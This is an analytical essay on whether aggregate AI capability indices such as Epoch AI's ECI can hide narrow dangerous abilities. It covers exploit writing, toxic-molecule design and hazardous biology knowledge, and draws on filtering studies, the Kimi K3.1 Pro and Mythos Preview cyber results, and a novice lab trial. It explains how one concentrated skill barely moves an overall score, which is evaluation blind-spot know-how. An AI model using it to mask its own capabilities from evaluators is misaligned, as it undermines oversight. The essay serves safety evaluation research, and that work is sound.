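Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for dimensions beyond the general one in the data behind the ECI. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models up to GPT-5 with at least eight scores. The first principal component captured about half of the variation. Its listed weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it amounts to a general score.

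A second component was borderline when compared with the components of random data. Models score high on it if they are better at agentic tasks (operating a computer or working through a long job) and worse at vision and the hardest mathematics than their general scores suggest. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

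This pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. But the five versions of Claude are closely related, so the component may reflect little more than one difference between two companies. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which could make related models look more alike than they are.

### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI relates the result to its two explanations for why benchmark scores correlate. Either the scores reflect one underlying ability, which it calls a "deep" world, or developers improve many separate abilities at once, which it calls a "contingent" world.

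AI has at times looked specialised and at times general. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. That spending is not conclusive either, because training on specialised data might improve other skills too.

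Whether an overall score can be a dependable warning depends on which of the two readings is correct. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide among ten skills, one of which is exploit writing, and each unit raises a skill by 5 points. If the general factor is contingent, dividing the effort evenly raises every skill by 5 points, while putting it all into exploit writing raises that skill by 50 points and the others by nothing. The average rises by 5 points either way, so it doesn't show which skills improved. If the general factor is deep, the developer can't raise exploit writing by 50 points and leave the other skills unchanged.

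Even in a deep world, someone would have to find out which overall score corresponds to a dangerous level of skill. Once they had, that threshold would apply to any model, however its developer had trained it. In a contingent world, the correlation reflects where developers have put their effort, and it lasts only as long as they keep making similar choices.

### Evidence that could separate them

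Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they cannot have been trained on and checking whether the general score predicts the results, rather than collecting more of the usual correlations. However, outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. In August 2026 Epoch AI reported that models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also wrote software in rare programming languages almost as well as in common ones. Both results favour the deep reading, though these tasks may still resemble familiar ones.

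A more direct method is to train a model on one skill and see whether its other skills change. Several groups have done this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

Some results are hard to explain if the general factor in models is purely contingent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer's command line responds to instructions. Its score on that task rose by 14.2 points, and its scores for software engineering, web search and calling external tools rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 5.0 points without any training on them. But all four tasks involve predicting how a digital environment will respond, so they may be variants of one skill. *GlyphBench* (2026) found transfer between less similar tasks. Training on 100 games improved performance on 31 separate reasoning tasks more than training on mathematics or code did.

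Other results count against a purely deep world. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models trained on the same mathematics problems both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding code to the training data improved coding but not everything else. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a small model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects it was trained on. Its scores on logic and puzzles, however, improved mainly when it was trained on those subjects. The model may have already learned a good deal of mathematics, so that almost any training in reasoning helped it apply that mathematics.

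The truth therefore seems to lie between the two readings, with some skills transferring much more broadly than others. Nobody in these experiments trained a model to write exploits, but the results suggest that doing so would probably raise its coding scores to some extent, since exploit writing is a kind of programming. It might do little for the model's knowledge of law or biology. An evaluator who tracked coding benchmarks separately would then be more likely to notice the change than one who saw only the overall score.

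## How an aggregate score is built, and how it can conceal one strong ability

If a developer trains a model to be excellent at one skill and leaves it ordinary at everything else, how much its overall score rises depends on how the score is calculated. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, is a good example because its formula and list of benchmarks are public.

### The formula

The ECI borrows from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It gives each AI model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. Ho and colleagues compare capability and difficulty to chess ratings, which exist for puzzles as well as players. The three numbers together predict the model's score on the benchmark:

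predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, *C* − *D* is zero and the predicted score is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% as *C* rises above *D* and 0% as *C* falls below it.

The slope sets how quickly the score changes near the middle of the curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

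| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty and worse at separating models far above or below it.

### Fitting and scaling

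Researchers can't observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so they estimate all three together from a table of benchmark scores with many gaps. In the original version, Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusted these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

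Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to *Alexander Barry*, its page listing that researcher's reports. This gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The index now covers 59 benchmarks, up from 38 in the original version, and 264 AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch corrects for lucky guesses and takes each AI model's best result across different settings.

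The benchmark scores don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, and places the other models relative to them.

### The same order on every benchmark

The Bayesian model allows only positive slopes, so the formula has to predict the same ranking of models on every benchmark.

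1. Suppose model X has a higher *C* than model Y.
2. On any benchmark, subtracting the same *D* from both leaves X ahead.
3. Multiplying both results by the same positive *a* also leaves X ahead.
4. The S-shaped curve always rises, so X has the higher predicted score.

The formula therefore cannot reproduce a reversal like that between H.M. and K.F. on their memory tests.

Real models produce reversals. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, which implies Astra should do better on every benchmark. But when Epoch recalculated the scores using only software engineering benchmarks, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. On mathematics, Astra scored 170.

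The problem is worse when people are tested too. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single index can reproduce both orderings.

The Policy Lab's researchers therefore rated each test-taker on four axes instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. The four numbers predicted left-out scores much better than a single number did. But they had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, and repeated runs produced the same four axes only after the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts do at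 least as well as non-experts on every skill. Four numbers can still hide a skill that has no axis of its own.

### One strong ability among forty benchmarks

A simplified case shows how little one exceptional skill moves the index. Suppose there are 40 benchmarks, all with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A model scores 0.50 on 39 of them and 0.95 on the last, which tests exploit writing. This example treats the slopes and difficulties as known, so only *C* has to be estimated, and it leaves out the small penalty for extreme values.

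1. Because the benchmarks are identical, the formula predicts the same score on all 40.
2. The single prediction with the smallest total squared error is the mean, (39 × 0.50 + 0.95) ÷ 40 = 0.511.
3. Working backwards through the formula, *C* is the natural logarithm of 0.51125 ÷ 0.48875, or 0.045.

The exploit-writing score alone would give a *C* of 2.94, the logarithm of 0.95 ÷ 0.05. The overall estimate has risen from 0 to only 1.5% of that value.

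We can convert 0.045 to ECI points by dividing it by a benchmark's slope on the published scale. The slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML give about 0.2 and 0.6 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so the exceptional skill adds only as much to the score as one or two weeks of ordinary progress. If the model were scored on exploit writing alone, its score would be 14 to 37 points higher.

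Changing the method does not help much. The Bayesian model gives a *C* of about 0.07 if every benchmark has typical noise of ten percentage points. Least squares gives about 0.11 if the exploit benchmark has a slope of 3 instead of 1, so that it discriminates much more sharply than the others.

The number of benchmarks that test the skill matters far more. The table shows the same model, which scores 0.95 on every exploit-writing benchmark and 0.50 on every other benchmark.

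| Exploit-writing benchmarks out of 40 | Mean score | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.545 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.950 | 2.94 |

The choice of benchmarks implicitly sets the weights in an aggregate score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

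Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* includes 2025 data on a real model with a lopsided profile. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model specialised in programming, had an ECI of 84.5, the lowest in the data. Falcon-40B, a much larger general model, had 104.4, a gap as large as that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Yet the small model solved 35% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, while Falcon solved 25%. The small model may owe part of its lead to training on similar problems, but its index score would still have led people to expect much worse arithmetic.

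### Skills that no benchmark tests

If none of the 40 benchmarks tests exploit writing, *C* is exactly 0, even if the model can write a working exploit every time.

This is close to the ECI's position on cybersecurity. Epoch acknowledges that the general index has few cybersecurity benchmarks. Of the 59 benchmarks on its current list, only Cybench and ExploitBench are plainly about hacking. WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, is not on the list. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on the separate cyber index, which relies mainly on benchmarks outside the list.

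Adding a benchmark to the list does not ensure that every model is tested on it. A model can receive an ECI with as few as four benchmark scores, and none of them has to involve hacking. Epoch AI gets its Cybench scores from developers' reports, so a model has no score there if its developer never ran the test or chose not to publish the result. Conversely, an early version of Mythos Preview has a score on the Epoch AI cyber index but no general ECI.

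Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialised models may receive low scores. It does so in answer to a question about why a model that leads some benchmarks does not have a higher ECI. The index is meant to reflect performance across many benchmarks, so excelling at one is not enough for a high score.

### Why a strong general factor is not enough protection

One could object that lopsided models must be rare because benchmark scores correlate so strongly. We can use the one-factor model from human intelligence testing to estimate how rare they would be.

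Suppose every test has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, *g*. Each test's residual then has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Suppose also that a model's *g* is exactly average.

1. Its expected score on each test is also average.
2. To score more than one standard deviation above average on a test, and so beat about 84% of all models, it needs a residual greater than 1.
3. That is 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 of the residual's own standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 4.8% of models exceed this.
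4. With 20 tests of different domains and independent residuals, the chance of never exceeding it is 0.952²⁰, or about 38%.

About 62% of models with average *g* would therefore stand out in at least one of the 20 domains. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which implies loadings of about 0.85. With those loadings, the share is still a little over 40%. An evaluator who knows only *g* also cannot tell which domain a model stands out in.

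The 62% is an upper estimate for these loadings because residuals in related domains, such as exploit writing and ordinary programming, probably rise together, which would concentrate the high scores in fewer models. Some of the residual is also luck that would disappear on a retest.

A model that beats 84% of others is not necessarily dangerous. If danger begins two standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% of average models reach it in any of the 20 domains. That estimate could be far too low because it assumes a bell curve, which fits musical savants very poorly and may also fit specially trained models poorly.

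By the same calculation, an overall score is less likely to conceal a strong ability when the model is weak. A model whose *g* is one standard deviation below average has only about a 2.7% chance of scoring more than one standard deviation above average in any of the 20 domains. This supports METR's use of low ceilings on general benchmarks as part of a safety case, at least for models that nobody has trained for a dangerous skill.

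### Does capability have a unit?

Even if every model had a uniform ability profile, it would be unclear what one point on the index measures. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that capability has no natural unit. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. But a student who gets six of ten mathematics questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, not 50% better.

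The ECI's formula converts scores into distances, which appears to avoid this problem, but Lewis points out that these distances come from the S-shaped curve, which Epoch adopted by convention. On that curve, with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% correspond to capabilities of −1, 0 and 2, so the second step is twice as large as the first. A straight line with flat ends fits the data about equally well, but would make the second step only about 1.65 times as large.

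Lewis considers the choice of curve fairly minor, since most reasonable curves would rank the models in much the same order. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark, from chess puzzles to science questions. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and one could stretch or shrink the gaps between them almost at will.

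Other measures can give very different gaps between models. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lewis notes that it was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. The ECI shows much steadier growth. Lewis thinks neither measure gives the true size of the advance.

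Epoch AI agrees that an ECI value is meaningless by itself, but writes that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis's argument is a good reason to doubt this. The argument is less of a problem for a rule such as "test every model above 140 for dangerous skills", which depends only on the order of the models. A rule that treats any model 10 points behind the leader as safe also depends on 10 points meaning the same thing everywhere on the scale.

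When models have uneven abilities, even their ranking is in doubt. Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 ranked higher depended on how much mathematics counted relative to software engineering, and Lewis sees no uniquely correct way to weigh one ability against another. New benchmarks can also change the balance between abilities. If researchers add many difficult coding tests, models that are good at coding will rise, partly because the index now measures something slightly different.

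### What an index is still good for

An index can track progress over many years and predict some results that were not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

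Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when progress had not accelerated, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

Lewis doubts that the real acceleration in 2024 was as clear as it looked. Benchmarks for multi-step reasoning multiplied at about the time reasoning models arrived, and these benchmarks separate strong models more sharply than older tests do. This could have exaggerated the change in both the ECI and the time horizon, though Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation "far from conclusive".

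For a specific question, such as whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, Lewis recommends more concrete evidence: security incidents, insurance premiums, reported software vulnerabilities and tests of hacking skill. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly suggests tracking important milestones directly and comparing samples of models' work side by side.

The formula behind an index can also help find an unusual skill, because it predicts a score on every benchmark. In the 40-benchmark example, it predicts 0.51 for exploit writing, but the model scores 0.95. Anyone who saw that gap of 0.44 would know to investigate exploit writing, even though the published value of *C* barely changed. This works only if someone has tested the model on exploit writing.

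## Do dangerous abilities come apart from general capability?

A double dissociation in AI, like the one between H.M. and K.F., would require one system that has a dangerous ability but is weak overall, and another that is strong overall but lacks that ability. Researchers have built systems close to both descriptions in biology and chemistry, but dangerous and general abilities have proved harder to separate in cybersecurity.

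### Specialised scientific models

Some programs do only one scientific job. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes one that a small company used to propose molecules for new medicines. The program normally avoided molecules that looked toxic. As an experiment, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents.

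The researchers made none of these molecules, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a list would still have to produce a compound and handle it safely, and the program could not help with either. It also could not read or answer exam questions.

Biological design tools have since gone further. In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues used models trained on DNA sequences to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are harmless to people, but they can reproduce, and the models that helped design them have no command of ordinary language. Specialists still chose the starting point, screened the designs and did all the laboratory work.

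Neither system has an ECI, because neither can take the tests used to calculate it. A rule such as "examine every model with a high overall score" would therefore never apply to them.

This kind of dissociation is arguably trivial, since a chess program is narrow too. A drug-design program and a chatbot have so little in common that comparing them reveals almost nothing about whether skills separate inside a language model. But the drug-design tools are no less dangerous for that, and an overall capability score is still bad at identifying them.

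A language model trained for one dangerous field would be a closer parallel to a savant. *XekRung Technical Report* (Alibaba Security AGI Lab, 2026) describes a model built for cybersecurity. The lab trained it in several stages using large amounts of artificial security data, and reports state-of-the-art results on cybersecurity benchmarks within its comparison group. But the lab also tracked the model's general abilities and tried to improve them along with its security skills. Commercial developers have good reason to do this, because a security assistant that can't follow instructions or write a clear report is not much use. XekRung therefore does not show how weak a model's general abilities could be before its specialised skill also failed.

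### Training a model without hazardous text

A developer who wants a capable model without a particular dangerous ability can remove the relevant text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained one model on a full dataset and others on versions without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

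The strictest version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so the filter removed only about 5% of that stage's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

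O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, which cover related topics without revealing anything harmful. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models scored low, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on related text. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge a model has already learned, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments).

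These models had the same design, size and amount of training. They were about equally good at everything else, so a difference in general capability cannot explain the difference in hazardous knowledge. This is strong evidence that an overall score can miss dangerous knowledge, at least in small models.

However, knowledge is probably easier to remove than skill. Deleting documents removes a fact that appears in only a few of them, but a model may be able to assemble a skill from many harmless examples. The filtered models lacked hazardous facts but could still reason about them when someone supplied them in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering combined with other methods, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

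The models were also far from dangerous to begin with, since half marks on a multiple-choice test shows only modest knowledge. It is still uncertain whether filtering works as cleanly in models hundreds of times larger.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried something similar with a much larger model and a skill instead of a body of facts. It publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can download and modify them.

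Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at first looked like a capable model with limited hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target program. The most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network, K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

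The two institutes call these results preliminary, and it isn't clear that K3 lacked knowledge of security. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, reports strong results on short, self-contained technical tasks. K3 may have struggled with long sequences of steps. AISI ran into the same ambiguity with another open model, GLM-5.2, which stalled partway through a simulated attack. A model can stall because it lacks the hacking skill for one step or because it cannot keep a long plan going, and a record of how far it got doesn't show which. If planning was the problem, K3's poor cyber results reflected a weakness in a general ability, which is the opposite of a dissociation.

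Another possible explanation is that K3 learned by imitating another model. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the cyber results lend some support to this. A model trained this way might do well on tasks those outputs cover and worse on the rest. That could explain K3's uneven profile, though the profile is only weak evidence that the accusation is true.

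In October 2026, Moonshot released K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training. For the public version, Moonshot removed security-related data at two stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tried both versions on an in-house test of real, recently disclosed flaws, allowing three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's figures for K3 and for a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

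| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (the public version) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The public version had strong general abilities. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 61.2% on a benchmark of long coding projects, up from 55.95% for K3. But these figures compare the public version with other models. Testing whether removing the security data weakened its general abilities would require general scores for the version that kept the data.

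Removing the security data doubled the model's failure rate on the exploit test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the public version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. K3.1 Pro gained 57.2 points over K3 with the security data and 47.7 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. That share may be too high because scores near 100% leave little room to improve. On a logarithmic scale that allows for this ceiling, like the one behind the ECI, about 73% remained.

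This partial result is weak evidence in both directions. Exploit writing might come mostly from general coding skill, in which case no filter could remove it without making the model a worse programmer. Or the filter may have missed much of the relevant material. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so removing data from the later stages could not remove abilities K3 already had. In lesion research, a failure to separate two abilities may likewise mean only that the researcher damaged the wrong area. The 9.5-point fall doesn't prove that exploit writing is separable either, because the removed tasks may only have given the model practice in the format of the test.

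Kimi K3.1 Pro is a poor example of a generally capable model that lacks dangerous abilities. In December 2026, AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

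Removing the security data may, however, have changed a ranking. K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model on the exploit test if Moonshot had released the version trained on that data, but the public version trails DeepSeek's by 4.7 points. If K3.1 Pro is the more capable model in general, the choice of training data reversed their order on this test. The gap is small, though, and could easily be luck unless the test has something like 500 tasks.

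The gains from K3 to K3.1 Pro also need not reflect a specialised jump in hacking. Even without the security data, the score on exploits rose by 48 points while the score on long coding projects rose by only 5, but one broad improvement can raise two scores by very different amounts. An attack that nearly works scores nothing on an exploit test of this kind, so a modest gain in reliability could turn many near misses into successes.

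### Mythos Preview and the Cyber ECI

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best-known candidate for a general model with an outsized dangerous skill. Anthropic considered its hacking ability serious enough to restrict access and let selected organisations fix their software first. Sceptics suspected that this ability was exaggerated, and Epoch AI tried to settle the question by combining public results into an index of cyber ability, the Cyber ECI.

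The June 2026 analysis used about fifteen sets of benchmarks. Many are puzzles in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In others, the model must write a working exploit for a known flaw in real software, given a description of the flaw, or is scored on how far it gets through a simulated network. Only one is explicitly about defence. In another, NL2Bash, the model turns plain instructions into computer commands, which is closer to ordinary programming than to hacking.

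On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch judges that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Much of its lead came from four tests, including the two newest collections of exploit tasks. Several older benchmarks could not separate the leading models because those models already got nearly everything right.

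Part of the public argument came from people confusing two versions of the model. An early version performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April performed much better. Some people who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 had looked at the early version's results.

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on a cyber index is evidence of a dissociation only if the model was less far ahead on general benchmarks. The evidence on general capability from the same period is thin. AISI calculates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that METR's time horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it. Adding the model steepens the trend, so it was probably ahead on ordinary software work too. The comparison doesn't show how many months ahead it was, so we can't tell whether the cyber lead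 was larger.

The Cyber ECI also cannot show whether hacking ability has grown faster than general ability over the years, because Epoch AI rescales each of its specialised indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. This rescaling removes any long-term difference in growth rates, though a sudden jump by one model remains visible.

The two versions of Mythos Preview would make a better test, because they are the same model at different points in its training and their cyber scores differ clearly. If their general scores were nearly the same, hacking ability would have risen with little change in general capability. Epoch has no general score for the early version, so outsiders cannot make the comparison.

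### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The Cyber ECI mostly measures exploit writing. Epoch AI could not identify a public benchmark for vulnerability discovery that was still hard enough to test the best models, so it counted reported vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

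The release of Mythos Preview could explain the timing, but so could increased spending, which is a simpler explanation. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models on this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to check their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

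The security company AISLE reports that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is the closest example in cybersecurity to a dangerous skill in a model with weak general capability. However, recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program without knowing where to look. Still, an attacker can easily divide the search among many copies of a cheap model, and needs only one success.

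If small models can find flaws but only the largest can exploit them reliably, then exploiting flaws depends more on general capability than finding them does. A single cyber score would hide that difference. An attacker skilled enough to write exploits could use a small model to find flaws and would not need a frontier model.

### Hacking as a by-product of general progress

AISI's tests suggest another interpretation of all these results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* summarises the institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements, in areas such as programming and working independently, rather than something developers train for. AISI itself presented this more as a possibility than a finding. If it is right, few models should be generally capable but bad at hacking, or excellent at hacking but bad at everything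 else.

AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, defined as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The figure for METR's broader software tasks was 4.2 months. These rates imply roughly sixfold and sevenfold growth per year, so the two abilities have advanced at a similar pace.

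This is suggestive, but the rates are uncertain. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure how good they were. Two abilities can also grow at the same rate for separate reasons if developers put similar effort into both.

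Moonshot's experience is better evidence, because the company changed the training data and observed the result. Most of K3.1 Pro's improvement at writing exploits remained after Moonshot removed the security data, as expected on the by-product view. But Moonshot traced the skill partly to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Including such tasks is a form of deliberate training, even if the developer's goal was a better programmer, so this evidence counts against Maier's conclusion that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose.

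Evidence from outside cybersecurity also supports the by-product view. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored dozens of language models on general capability and compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. They wanted to stop developers from passing off ordinary progress as progress on safety. Models with higher general scores tended to have more of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests.

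We would expect dangerous abilities to correlate with general capability among models trained on similar internet text, because a larger model retains more of everything in that text, including the dangerous parts. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a developer can break this correlation by removing less than a tenth of the training data.

Hacking ability is probably mostly a by-product of general capability. Current models that are good at writing exploits are also good at programming, and no published case comes close to a savant that excels at hacking but is weak elsewhere. However, a general index also measures abilities other than programming and independent work, so coding and agentic benchmarks would probably give better warning of hacking ability than the overall score.

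If AI models gain hacking ability as their general capability improves, general scores give evaluators some warning, but developers cannot avoid the danger by choosing not to train models to hack.

### Biological knowledge and laboratory work

In biology, a further gap lies between knowing things and being able to help someone do them. Language models already beat experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and of planning or correcting laboratory procedures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this expertise helps beginners do laboratory work.

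The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, gave them four hours of training in using language models, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models. These were the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments.

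Three of the tasks made up the core of the work. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect on the final result. Other measures give some sign of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step but one. In an analysis devised after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and more than a doubling.

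The records of what participants asked help explain the modest effect. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but they often made mistakes that a novice could not easily spot on a task that required exact designs and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

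More than two-thirds of the AI group grew cells, but only about one in twenty completed the core sequence, as expected for a project that depends on many abilities at once.

The models in the trial are more than a year old, and a repeat with today's much stronger models could well find a larger effect. But the trial is still a reason to be careful with arguments based on benchmarks of dangerous knowledge. If a high score on such a benchmark does not mean that the model can help a novice complete the work, then a correlation between the benchmark and general capability does not show that the danger increases with general capability.

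### Which dangers are narrow

Programs with no general ability can design molecules or biological sequences, which makes this the clearest example of a narrow dangerous ability. Hazardous knowledge is also narrow, because developers can leave it out of a model and keep nearly everything else. An overall capability score is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has this design ability or hazardous knowledge.

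Attacking an entire company network requires technical skill, planning, persistence over many steps and the ability to recover from mistakes. Producing a biological agent requires all of these plus hands-on work. A system working alone is likely to fail at such projects if it is weak in any of these areas, so a low overall score is fairly good evidence that it could not complete them.

Writing an exploit for a known flaw falls somewhere between the abilities that depend on general capability and those that can be trained separately. It draws heavily on ordinary programming, and removing security data from K3.1 Pro's later training left most of the skill in place. But a computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer could train for it intensively. Nobody has yet published a test of how much such training could improve exploit writing in an otherwise weak language model.

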